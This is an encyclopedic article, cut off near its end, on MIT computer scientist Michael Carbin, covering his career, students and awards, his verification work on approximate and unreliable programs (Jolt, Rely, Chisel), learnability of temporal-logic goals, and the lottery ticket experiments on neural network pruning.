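# Michael Carbin: programming languages researcher at MIT and co-founder of MosaicML

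## Carbin's career, students and awards

Michael Carbin is an associate professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he leads the Programming Systems Group. He studies computation that may not give the exact answer, whether because the hardware makes mistakes, because someone traded exactness for speed, or because the program is a neural network rather than handwritten code. His best-known result is the lottery ticket hypothesis, a 2019 finding about small trainable networks inside large ones, which he published with his student Jonathan Frankle. He also co-founded two companies, MosaicML and Unconventional AI. MosaicML sold tools for training neural networks. Unconventional AI aims to build far more energy-efficient computers for AI. It dates from 2025, according to *Unconventional AI*, a page by Lightspeed, one of its investors.

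Carbin trained as a programming languages researcher. People in that field design languages and build compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. They also work on semantics, giving every program an exact mathematical meaning, usually a rule that determines which outputs go with which inputs. A semantics is needed to state precisely, and to prove, that a compiler's faster version of a program does the same thing as the original. According to MIT's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (Course 6)*, Carbin's undergraduate course in the field runs from parsing and semantics to garbage collection (reclaiming memory that a program no longer needs) and generating machine code while a program is running. Students spend the semester building a virtual machine in groups.

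### Stanford and Microsoft Research

Carbin began with program analysis, which works out facts about a program without running it. As an undergraduate at Stanford, he joined Monica Lam, John Whaley and others in expressing such analyses as database queries, which a solver answers for the whole program. For instance, a query can find which variables could ever refer to the same piece of memory. The queries rely on enormous tables, which the Stanford researchers stored as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can save a lot of space by keeping only one copy of any repeated structure. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order in which it tests its variables, and a bad order can make the method unusable. Carbin's honors thesis of May 2006 was about learning good orders. It won Stanford's Wegbreit Prize for the best undergraduate honors thesis in computer science.

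He also worked at Microsoft Research as an undergraduate. His subject there was type-safe compile-time metaprogramming, according to a Princeton University talk announcement from his doctoral years. In this technique, code writes other code during compilation, with a guarantee that the generated code will not confuse one kind of data with another. He published a paper with Manuel Fähndrich and James Larus in 2006.

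### The doctorate: programs that change their meaning

Martin Rinard advised Carbin's doctoral work at MIT. Much of Carbin's early research concerned self-healing software, which keeps running after an error that would normally stop it. Carbin was one of fourteen authors of a 2009 paper on automatically patching errors in software already in use. Two later systems, Jolt (2011) and Bolt (2012), detected infinite loops and got programs out of them. Bolt could do this without any earlier change to the compiled program.

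After Jolt pushes a program out of a loop, the program no longer does what its author wrote. Approximate computing also changes what a program does, saving time or energy by letting the program or its hardware return less exact results. MIT ILP's *Prof. Michael J Carbin*, written for an industrial audience, argues that some parts of a program matter more to its correctness than others, so an engineer can find the less critical parts and replace them with versions that take less time or energy. The engineer still needs a way to tell whether the altered program is acceptable.

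A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof covers all of them. Suppose a program averages the brightness of an image with an even number of pixels, each between 0 and 255, and someone makes it about twice as fast by reading only every second pixel. Let A be the average of the pixels that the fast version reads and B the average of those it skips. The original returns (A + B)/2 and the fast version returns A, so the results differ by |A − B|/2. Since A and B both lie between 0 and 255, the difference is at most 127.5 for any image. Similar reasoning shows that the fast version never reads outside the image's memory, because the position starts at the first pixel and only moves forward, and the loop stops once it has passed the last one.

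(The bound of 127.5 is also close to useless. In an ordinary photograph neighboring pixels are much alike, and the real difference would be tiny. Worst-case proofs are often like this, holding without exception while telling you little about the typical case.)

To avoid inventing a new argument for every program of realistic size, researchers devise a program logic, a set of rules for deriving statements about a program step by step from its text, so that a computer can check the derivation. Carbin's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Logical reasoning for approximate and unreliable computation*, presents two systems along these lines. The first is a language and logic for proving worst-case properties of a deliberately changed program. These include safety, such as the absence of invalid memory accesses, and accuracy, such as a limit on how far the new result strays from the old one. The second is a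 language and an automated analysis for quantitative reliability, the probability that a program gives the same result on unreliable hardware as it would on hardware that never errs. Unreliable hardware has operations or memory that sometimes produce a wrong value without signalling it.

Carbin presented these as the first general systems for reasoning precisely about such programs. He said they were needed because researchers and companies were reluctant to adopt techniques that change what a program does, since the changed program might be unsafe or inaccurate. Ordinary compiler optimizations avoid this problem by preserving the program's semantics. Carbin wanted to allow changes to the semantics and still be able to state exactly which properties of the program held.

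### On the MIT faculty

According to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2022 promotions*, Carbin earned his PhD in 2015, worked at Microsoft Research, came to MIT as a visiting scientist in March 2015 and became an assistant professor in January 2016. The department promoted him to associate professor without tenure in July 2021 and gave him tenure from December 3, 2021. That five-month gap was short compared with the three years that Guy Bresler, Stefanie Jegelka and Luqiao Liu, three colleagues in the same announcement, waited between the two steps.

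Carbin has remained an associate professor at MIT since the founding of Unconventional AI. The faculty list in MIT's *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* gives him that rank and does not mark him as on leave, though it marks more than twenty others as away for all or part of the academic year. MIT EECS's *Courses offered in Spring-2026* lists him as one of four instructors of Fundamentals of Programming, a foundational undergraduate course.

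Neural networks entered his research after he joined the faculty, and they are programs of a very different sort from the image averager. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed simple function to the next layer. The programmer chooses the layout but not the weights, which usually start out random. Training then adjusts them. The computer runs the network on examples, computes a single number L, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs were, and works out for every weight w how L would change if w changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

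w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

A trained neural network may recognize cats in photographs very well, but nobody can write down the exact function from photographs to "cat", so there is no specification against which to prove the network correct. Researchers instead hold back some examples from training and count how many the trained network gets right. Carbin's research therefore rests on both theorems and experiments, and a result of one kind can't simply replace a result of the other. There is still some continuity, because pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller, is an approximation much like skipping every second pixel.

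### Students and collaborators

Carbin sorts the uncertainty that the Programming Systems Group studies by where it enters a system. It can enter through the environment, as with a noisy sensor; through the implementation, when a neural network or an approximation replaces exact code; or through the execution, when the hardware makes errors. The students' topics fit this scheme fairly well, though a few fit only partly.

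Eric Atkinson used probabilistic programming to handle uncertainty in the environment. In a probabilistic language, the programmer describes how hidden quantities, such as a robot's position, give rise to noisy measurements, and the language's implementation computes the likely values of those quantities from the measurements. With Guillaume Baudart, Louis Mandel and others, Atkinson and Carbin extended the idea to programs that run continuously on a stream of incoming data, where memory use should not grow without limit. Cambridge Yang studied agents that learn by trial and reward, and which goals such agents can learn to meet. Benjamin Sherman worked on computation with real numbers, which ordinary computers round. He developed languages that compute with them exactly, to whatever precision the user demands, with applications to modelling solid shapes. Sherman went on to Waymo, the self-driving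 car company.

Carbin's main student on neural networks was Frankle, who did the lottery ticket work and then co-founded MosaicML with him. Carbin and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley co-advised Tian Jin, who studied how pruning affects a network's performance on examples it has not seen. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy co-authored Jin's study and several of Frankle's earlier papers on pruning.

Alex Renda studied neural networks as replacements for existing programs. In *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021) call a model that mimics a program a surrogate and describe three patterns for using one in software development. Renda had already worked on two examples with Charith Mendis, then a student at MIT. Ithemal, which they built with Carbin and the MIT compiler researcher Saman Amarasinghe, is a neural network that predicts how quickly a processor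 will run a short sequence of instructions. DiffTune uses a learned surrogate of a processor simulator to find better settings for the simulator. Renda (2024) wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject under Carbin, also titled *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*. That year, Logan Weber, Jesse Michel, Renda and Carbin published a paper on learning to compile programs into neural networks (ML Anthology, *Renda, Alex*).

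Brett Boston, a master's student, built Leto, a system for verifying that a program handles hardware faults as its developer intended. Boston left for the company Galois. Charles Yuan designed programming languages for quantum computers, including Twist, which checks a programmer's assumptions about entanglement, the link between quantum values that lets an operation on one disturb another. In *Charles Yuan*, Yuan reports being an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and still researching languages and compilers for quantum information.

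Carbin's own list of students dates from 2022 and is a poor guide to who is in the group now. It lists Frankle, Renda and Yuan as current members, and includes Ellie Cheng among the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

Carbin's most important collaborator before he joined the faculty was Sasa Misailovic, who worked with him and Rinard on Jolt, Bolt and nearly all of the papers about approximate programs. Misailovic and Carbin later wrote a book chapter on programming unreliable hardware.

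### Awards and service

Carbin's first two major paper prizes came from OOPSLA, a leading programming languages conference, for work on unreliable or approximate computation. The 2013 prize went to the paper on Rely, the language for verifying quantitative reliability, and the 2014 prize to the paper on Chisel, which chooses the approximations automatically. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing, selected the Rely paper as a research highlight in 2016. That is decent evidence that the idea interested computer scientists outside the specialty, but it doesn't show whether anyone has built the hardware that would need it.

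The lottery ticket paper won a best paper award in 2019 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. MIT EECS, which as Carbin's employer is not a neutral source, wrote when announcing his tenure that the hypothesis "caused a sensation in the field" by contradicting common beliefs about sparsity in training, or when a network can do without most of its weights. Also in 2019, Sherman, Michel and Carbin received a distinguished paper award at ICFP, a functional programming conference, for their work on solid modelling.

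Most of the awards given to Carbin himself, rather than to one of his papers, were meant to support future work. He received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for promising junior faculty, in 2018 and a Sloan Research Fellowship, also for early-career researchers, in 2020. Google and Facebook gave him research awards in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 he also won MIT's Frank E. Perkins Award for excellence in advising graduate students.

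Carbin's work on program committees, which choose the papers a conference accepts, extended to machine learning in 2020. Every committee he lists through 2019 was for a conference on programming languages, software or computer systems. In 2020 he served on the committees of ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and by 2023 he was program co-chair of MLSys, which covers the intersection of machine learning and computer systems.

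## Proofs about unreliable programs and learning agents

Carbin's first proofs followed a run of experiments in Martin Rinard's group at MIT, where researchers altered working programs in drastic ways and found that many still gave useful results. One method was loop perforation, which makes a loop skip some of its iterations, as the image averager does when it reads every second pixel. Sidiroglou-Douskos, Misailovic and colleagues (2011), in *Managing performance vs. accuracy trade-offs with loop perforation*, first ran tests to weed out the critical loops, then perforated the others. The programs typically ran more than twice as fast, and up to seven times as fast, while their results changed by less than 10%. (Carbin was not an author of that paper.)

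Carbin helped develop Jolt, a tool that gets programs out of infinite loops. At the start of each pass through a loop, Jolt records the values that the last pass wrote. If two passes in a row leave the same values, the program is in an infinite loop, and the user can have Jolt jump to the code after it. In *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*, Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues tested the tool on eight infinite loops in five programs. Jolt detected seven of them, each in under a second, and missed one whose values changed on every pass. In all five programs, jumping out of the loop gave more useful output than killing the program. For two of the eight loops, the output was identical to that of the developers' later, corrected version.

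Jumping out works because these programs take their input one piece at a time, and the damage seldom spreads beyond the piece that caused the hang. For example, ctags, which indexes the definitions in source code, could hang on a Python file with two multi-line strings on the same line. After the jump, it might miss the definitions in the rest of that file, but it indexed the next files normally.

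Still, eight loops is a small sample, and a perforated program that passes every test may read outside an array on the next input. When an altered program crashes, its developer also can't tell whether the alteration caused the crash or exposed an existing bug. Carbin wanted proofs that would settle both questions before anyone ran the program.

### Relaxed programs

In *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs*, Carbin, Kim and colleagues (2012) call a program relaxed if it may execute in any of several ways, some less exact than the original. The programmer allows this with a "relax" statement, which lists variables and a condition. Those variables may take any values that satisfy the condition in the relaxed program, while the statement has no effect in the original. A second statement, "relate", specifies how a variable's value in the relaxed run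 must compare with its value in the original run, and the programmer must prove that this relation always holds.

Suppose the image averager reads every pixel, but the memory may return a brightness up to 2 too high or too low. A relax statement after each read lets the brightness take any value within 2 of the true one. The exact and relaxed runs visit the same pixels in the same order, so we can compare them pass by pass. If the running totals differ by at most 2i after i pixels, they differ by at most 2i + 2 = 2(i + 1) after the next one. The totals start out equal, so after n pixels they differ by at most 2n, and the averages (before rounding) by at most 2.

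The relax statement doesn't change the position in the image, so the position is the same in both runs. If the programmer has already proved that the original program never reads outside the image, proving the same for the relaxed program takes little additional work. Most of the proof effort therefore goes into the original program, where ordinary methods apply. The proof rules also help developers trace bugs. Programmers rely on assumptions they have never proved, and in a verified program a relaxed run can violate one only if some run of the original violates one too, so the developer can reproduce the fault in the original.

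Carbin and colleagues wrote about 8,000 lines of code and proof scripts to prove the rules sound in Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. The relaxed programs they verified were small.

The original and relaxed runs can't be compared pass by pass once they take different branches. Loop perforation causes this because the perforated loop finishes after fewer passes. While the runs are on different branches, the rules treat the relaxed run on its own, and the programmer can't use a relate statement. In *Verified integrity properties for safe approximate program transformations*, Carbin, Kim and colleagues (2013) tested a compiler that verifies integrity properties for perforated loops. These properties are the conditions that keep a program from crashing or performing an illegal operation.

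Worst-case proofs are also a poor fit for some hardware. If a circuit is nearly always right but occasionally returns an arbitrary number, the worst case is terrible no matter how rare those errors are. A useful guarantee for such hardware has to involve probability.

### Rely: counting the chances of error

Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard (2013), in *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, presented Rely, a small programming language with an automatic analysis. The programmer marks the variables that may sit in unreliable memory and the operations that may run on unreliable circuits. Each function also carries a specification such as

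int<0.99*R(x, y)>

Here R(x, y) is the probability that x and y are both correct when the function starts. The probability that the function returns a correct integer must be at least 0.99 times R(x, y). Because R(x, y) is a joint probability, nobody has to assume that errors in x and y are independent, and they often aren't if both values came from the same earlier calculation.

The analysis also needs a table of the hardware's error probabilities. It then works backward from the returned value, asking at each line what has to be correct for the result to be correct. Take a function that reads x from unreliable memory, adds 3 to get t, and doubles t to get z. Suppose the addition and the doubling are each correct with probability 0.9999, and the read with probability 0.999:

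R(z) ≥ 0.9999 · R(t)

R(t) ≥ 0.9999 · 0.999 · R(x)

R(z) ≥ 0.9999² · 0.999 · R(x) ≈ 0.9988 · R(x)

So if x is certain to be correct at the start, z is correct with probability at least 0.9988. A specification of 0.998*R(x) passes and one of 0.999*R(x) fails. In a chain of a hundred such steps, each using the previous result, the bound falls to 0.9988¹⁰⁰, or about 0.887.

These are lower bounds because the analysis counts only runs without errors. A run with errors can still produce the right answer by chance, for instance if a wrong value is later multiplied by zero. Rely doesn't require information about typical inputs or the wrong values the hardware tends to produce, both of which it would need to calculate how often this happens.

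Branches and loops complicate the calculation. If an unreliable comparison decides which branch runs, every variable assigned in either branch depends on that comparison, so Rely includes the comparison's reliability in the product. When several paths lead to a result, Rely uses the least reliable path as the bound. If a loop has a stated maximum number of iterations, Rely analyzes its body that many times. Without a maximum, the loop could perform any number of unreliable operations, so Rely assigns a reliability of zero to any variable the loop updates unreliably.

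(Some parts of the machine have to stay reliable throughout. Rely requires the processor to fetch instructions correctly and to check every array position before using it. An error can still spoil a number or send the program down the wrong branch, but it can't make the program read outside an array.)

Carbin and colleagues tried Rely on six routines of 21 to 87 lines, and the analysis took less than 0.35 seconds on each. One came from the video encoder x264. It compares a block of 16 by 16 pixels with 20 blocks from an earlier frame and picks the most similar. The hardware table, based on published work in computer architecture, allowed one error in ten million unreliable operations or reads. Each comparison of blocks involves 2,564 of these, so the whole search involves 51,280, and

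(1 − 10⁻⁷)⁵¹²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.9949

which meets the specification of 0.99. The UCLA computer scientist Todd Millstein (2016), in *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the Rely paper, observed that the problem had essentially become one of counting the operations that can err and affect a given value. Computers are very good at that.

The proof doesn't establish whether 0.99 is good enough for video, so Carbin and colleagues changed the encoder to make the search return the worst block instead of the best with a chosen probability. They then encoded 17 high-definition videos. The average quality loss was 0.4% when the search was right 99% of the time and 4.1% when it was right 90% of the time.

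Another routine uses Newton's method to find where a function equals zero. Checking its answer takes little computation, because the program only has to evaluate the function at that point and see whether the result is close to zero. The routine takes at most 40 steps, each using two function values that are each correct with probability 0.9999. Since 0.9999⁸⁰ is about 0.992, Rely could verify a reliability of 0.99. Carbin and colleagues projected that a program that reliably redoes the calculation whenever the check fails would run 1.32 times as fast as one that protects every step by duplicating work in software. The projection assumes that this duplication adds 40% to the running time.

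All these figures depend on the hardware table. If errors came once in a million operations instead of once in ten million, the bound for the same video search program would drop to about 0.95 and the verification would fail. If a chip errs more often than its table allows, the proof is still formally correct but useless. Reliability also doesn't measure the size of an error. If a brightness should be 100, values of 101 and 255 count as equally wrong.

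### Chisel: choosing where to allow errors

With Rely, the programmer has to decide which operations may be unreliable, and has to decide again for every new chip. Misailovic, Carbin and colleagues (2014), in *Chisel*, handed that choice to an optimizer. (One of the colleagues was Sara Achour, later a co-founder of Unconventional AI.) Each operation and each array gets a variable θ, which is 1 if it may be unreliable and 0 if it must be exact. Reliabilities multiply, but their logarithms add, so the requirement takes the form

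θ₁ log r₁ + θ₂ log r₂ + … ≥ log r

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reliabilities of the unreliable versions and r is the reliability that the programmer demands. This is a linear condition. Finding the choice of zeros and ones that saves the most energy is then an integer linear program, a standard kind of problem with good solvers.

Suppose the programmer requires a reliability of 0.999 for the three-step function above. Chisel could make either the memory read or both arithmetic operations unreliable, but not all three, since that would give only 0.9988. The better option is whichever saves more energy on the given chip.

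Misailovic and colleagues tested Chisel on five programs, and the solver took less than a second on each. The savings below are the best Chisel found over several hardware settings. The last column gives the saving with no reliability requirement.

| Program | Reliability demanded | Energy saved | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scaling | 0.995 | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Image compression (DCT) | 0.99992 | 8.7% | 20.1% |
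| Image decompression (IDCT) | 0.992 | 13.4% | 20.0% |
| Option pricing (Black-Scholes) | 0.999 | 9.9% | 17.4% |
| Equation solving (SOR) | 0.995 | 19.8% | 20.1% |

Compression did worst because it needed the strictest requirement, since one wrong coefficient can spoil 64 pixels. Over 95% of the savings came from storing data in unreliable memory rather than from unreliable arithmetic. Misailovic and colleagues calculated the savings from a model of the hardware's energy use, not from measurements on a chip.

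Chisel also lets a programmer require that the result be within a distance d of the exact one with probability at least r. With d = 5 and r = 0.999, a brightness of 101 instead of 100 is acceptable, while 255 may occur with probability at most 0.001. The guarantee doesn't limit how large those rare errors can be. The specifications for the five test programs covered only the probability of an exactly correct result, so the savings in the table don't show how well the combined guarantee on error size and probability works in practice.

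Sometimes a program's reliability alone limits its average error. A pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 255, so its squared error is at most 255². If the scaling program gets each pixel right with probability 0.995, the expected squared error is at most 0.005 · 255² for any image. That means an average of at least 23 decibels on the usual scale for image quality, where higher is better. The images used to set the requirement averaged 30.9 decibels.

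Chisel relies on tests to estimate output quality on typical inputs. A profiler injects errors and records how the output degrades. These estimates can be wrong in either direction. In the final runs, the option prices were much more accurate than predicted, but the equation solver's average error on one hardware setting was 8.6%, compared with a predicted 5.8%.

### The 2014 interview

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Carbin for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In MIRI's *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing*, Carbin said researchers didn't yet know whether deliberately inexact hardware would bring gains of 2 times or 100 times. They also didn't know whether to plan for frequent arbitrary errors, rare errors of limited size, or something in between. Chisel's results from the same year look modest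 by comparison. Even with every permitted operation and array unreliable, the energy savings under its hardware model were about a fifth, a gain of 1.25 times.

Carbin also said that compilers would need rethinking. A compiler speeds up a program by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, such as 2 · x with x + x. If a chip's adder errs more often than its multiplier, that replacement makes the program less reliable. For stronger guarantees, he wanted researchers to consider the algorithm a program implements, not just the program itself. Numerical analysts already have theorems about how errors grow or shrink in many algorithms, and these could support guarantees about accuracy and convergence.

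The published exchange is about program reliability. The two men mention machine learning only as an example of a computation that tolerates inexact results, and neither discusses whether methods like Rely could make an AI system safe.

### Goals that an agent can't be guaranteed to learn

Rely's bound falls to zero in a loop with no limit on its iterations, because even a tiny chance of error per iteration accumulates. Carbin later worked on a problem in reinforcement learning where unlimited time also rules out a guarantee. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions in an unfamiliar environment and learns from the results. Its designer usually expresses the goal as a numerical reward, but a reward that captures the intended behavior is hard to find. Some researchers therefore write goals in linear temporal logic, a language from program verification with operators such as F ("eventually")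 and G ("always"). "F goal" means that the agent reaches the goal at some point, and "G up" means that a balanced pole never falls.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a standard learning guarantee is possible for one of these goals if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. The guarantee requires a single algorithm that works in every environment with finitely many states and actions, without knowing the probabilities that govern the environment. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it observes before doing so may grow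 only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

To see why "eventually" fails, imagine a room with two buttons. One button opens the way to the goal with probability p at each press, and the other drops the agent into a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent may keep pressing forever, so the best policy reaches the goal with certainty, however small p is. But until something happens, the agent has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two possible arrangements. For small ε, keeping the failure probability down to δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

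N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that is 2,302 presses if p is one in a thousand and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, and p can be as small as you like, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues showed that every goal that isn't finitary has a pair of environments with the same difficulty. The difficulty remains even if the learner can test any action in any state, so better exploration can't solve it.

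Much of the trouble arises because "eventually" carries no penalty for delay. Reaching the goal after a billion presses counts as much as reaching it after one. If the reward shrank with time, a very small p would make both buttons nearly worthless, and choosing the wrong one would lose almost no reward.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every environment, so agents may still succeed in ordinary ones. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms learned the right button given enough samples, though they needed more samples as p fell.

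A designer who needs the guarantee can set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" is finitary and therefore learnable, and so is "keep the pole up for the next 100 steps". The designer can also keep the open-ended goal and assume more about the environment. In the button example, a designer who knows that p is at least 0.001 can calculate how many presses are enough. An earlier algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and others provides such a guarantee when given the smallest transition probability. Yang and colleagues conjectured that certain softened versions of temporal logic, which approach the original meaning as a parameter nears its limit, are learnable at any fixed setting of that parameter.

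## Experiments on neural networks and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Carbin explained how his proofs about programs relate to his experiments on neural networks in a 2019 essay. Carbin (2019), in *Overparameterization*, contrasts Software 1.0, which people write by hand, with Software 2.0, where they collect data and train a neural network to do the job. Machine learning researchers call a network overparameterized if it has more parameters than training examples. Carbin extends the word to ordinary programs that compute more, or more precisely, than the task requires. In both cases the excess makes development easier. A programmer who uses high precision everywhere doesn't have to work out what each operation needs, and large networks are easier to train than small ones. But the excess also costs time and energy, and Carbin argues that the two fields have arrived at the same ways of cutting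 it:

| Approximate computing | Neural networks | What both do |
|---|---|---|
| Precision tuning | Quantization | Use fewer bits per number |
| Loop perforation | Pruning | Skip part of the computation |
| Function substitution | Distillation | Replace a component with a cheaper imitation |

Pruning fits especially well. A programmer can write one layer of a network as two nested loops, with the outer loop running over the units and the inner loop over each unit's inputs. Skipping a pass of the inner loop removes one weight, and skipping a pass of the outer loop removes a whole unit. If a unit computes 0.9x + 0.01y − 0.7z, skipping the middle product changes the sum by only 0.01y. (One difference is that a pruned network can train further, so the remaining weights can make up for the loss. A perforated loop can't.)

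The essay also includes a small experiment that applies a machine-learning method to ordinary numerical programs. Carbin's group added random noise to every operation and used gradient descent to find how much noise each could tolerate before the program's average error grew too large. Operations that tolerated more noise could use fewer bits. On 10 of 15 test programs, this gave a smaller error with fewer bits than FPTuner, an existing tool. The results aren't fully comparable, however, because FPTuner guarantees a limit on the worst-case error, while Carbin's group measured the average error.

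### Validating neural networks

Carbin wrote that neural networks had so far been hard to interpret and reason about, which makes any system that contains one difficult to validate. Tasks like recognizing cats have no exact specification. Faults are also hard to trace, because people often can't interpret the numbers a network passes to the rest of a program. He thought approximate computing had faced similar problems and could offer two remedies.

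Carbin's method for relaxed programs could let developers use learned components wherever an approximation can't affect the properties they have proved. Suppose a navigation program checks every route against a list of closed roads before displaying it. A neural network could propose the routes, and the program would still never display one that uses a road on the list. The routes might still be terrible, because the method protects only the properties that somebody can write down.

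The other remedy is a statistical bound on the error. If a classifier gets a fraction e of n fresh test examples wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This is one of the simplest such bounds. With 10,000 examples, an observed error of 3% and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4.2%. It holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the test examples, so if the test used daytime photographs, the bound doesn't apply to photographs taken at night.

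### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Carbin asked whether people could train a small neural network from scratch, just as a skilled developer can often write an efficient program from the outset. Pruning could already remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but earlier researchers had found that the smaller network that remained was less accurate when they trained it from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) showed that this network can match the full network's accuracy if each remaining weight starts training at its original initial value.

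According to their hypothesis, a dense network (one with all its connections) with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from its share of those starting weights, in at most the same number of steps. Formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each to remove. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, meaning θ₀ with the removed weights set to zero, and reaches its lowest loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some m exists for which

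j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

with far fewer 1s in m than there are weights in the network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They searched for one as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and return to step 2.

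For instance, a weight that goes from 0.3 to 1.2 in training survives and returns to 0.3, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.02 disappears. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so ten rounds leave about 10.7%. (Frankle and Carbin used lower rates for some layers.)

Frankle and Carbin began with LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, LeNet reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, it still matched the full network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten categories, they tried three convolutional networks, a type that applies the same small filters across an image. The winning tickets reached their lowest loss up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks, and the best were more than 3 percentage points more accurate.

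Small networks might just be good at these tasks, so Frankle and Carbin ran two controls. First, they kept the winning ticket's connections but drew new random starting weights. On LeNet, accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights were left, whereas the winning ticket's accuracy did so only at 2.9%. Second, they chose the connections at random, and these networks learned more slowly and less accurately as they got sparser. So a good ticket seemed to need both the right connections and the right starting weights, although on two of the convolutional networks, moderate pruning did no harm even with new starting weights.

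The winning weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they didn't start out unusually close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training finds and mainly trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They said they hadn't tested this.

### Larger networks and rewinding

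The method already had problems on deeper networks in the first paper. On VGG-19, with 20 million weights, resetting gave no advantage over new random weights at the usual learning rate. It worked once Frankle and Carbin added warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. On ResNet-20, a smaller residual network that they mistakenly called ResNet-18, the method failed at the standard learning rate even with warmup.

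In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that the original starting weights helped only when they pruned individual weights and used a small learning rate, which gave lower accuracy than the usual rate. Frankle and Carbin replied that the starting weights matter only after heavy pruning. They agreed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from a new random start. Beyond that point, only the original starting weights worked, and they allowed up to 98.5% of the weights to be removed. This reply explains the role of sparsity well, but Frankle and Carbin still needed learning-rate warmup to get the result.

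Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) raised a bigger problem in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* when they couldn't reproduce the lottery ticket effect on either of two networks. One was ResNet-50, an image classifier, which they tested on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. The other was a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights in these tests.

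In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Carbin and colleagues including Frankle and Dziugaite confirmed that their method found no winning tickets on ImageNet. They then tried rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start. Rewinding ResNet-50 to the sixth of its 90 passes through the data produced a subnetwork that matched the full network's accuracy with 20% of the weights. When they reset the weights to their starting values instead, accuracy dropped as soon as they pruned anything.

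The revised hypothesis is weaker than the original, since the full network has to train for a while before the small one can train alone. But a failed search doesn't prove that no winning ticket exists, because even LeNet has about 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible masks and repeated pruning tries only a handful.

Why would a few passes of training make such a difference? Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, again with Carbin, looked at the randomness in training. They copied a network at step k and trained both copies to the end, showing them the examples in different random orders. If W₁ and W₂ are the final weights, they measured the error of the networks on the straight line between them:

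αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1

If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends, they called the network stable.

A network with just one weight w and loss (w² − 1)² illustrates the idea. The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1. If two copies start from the same point near 0, a little randomness can send one to 1 and the other to −1, and the loss halfway between them is 1. But if both start from w = 0.7, small random nudges won't stop either from reaching 1, so the loss doesn't rise between them.

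Only LeNet was stable from the start. On the other full networks, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 became stable 3% of the way through training and ResNet-50 after 20%. The pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, with ResNet-50's doing so after about 5.5%. At the heaviest pruning levels, they matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. Rewinding therefore seems to work by skipping the period in which chance determines where training ends up. The evidence is a correlation, though, and at lighter pruning levels subnetworks didn't always become stable and accurate at the same point.

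### Why finding a ticket is expensive

The search needs a fully trained network to learn which weights end up small. Pruning everything at once takes one full training run, but repeated pruning finds smaller tickets, and Frankle and Carbin trained each network 15 or more times in a row. Even if a chip could skip the removed weights perfectly, ten rounds would cost

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.46

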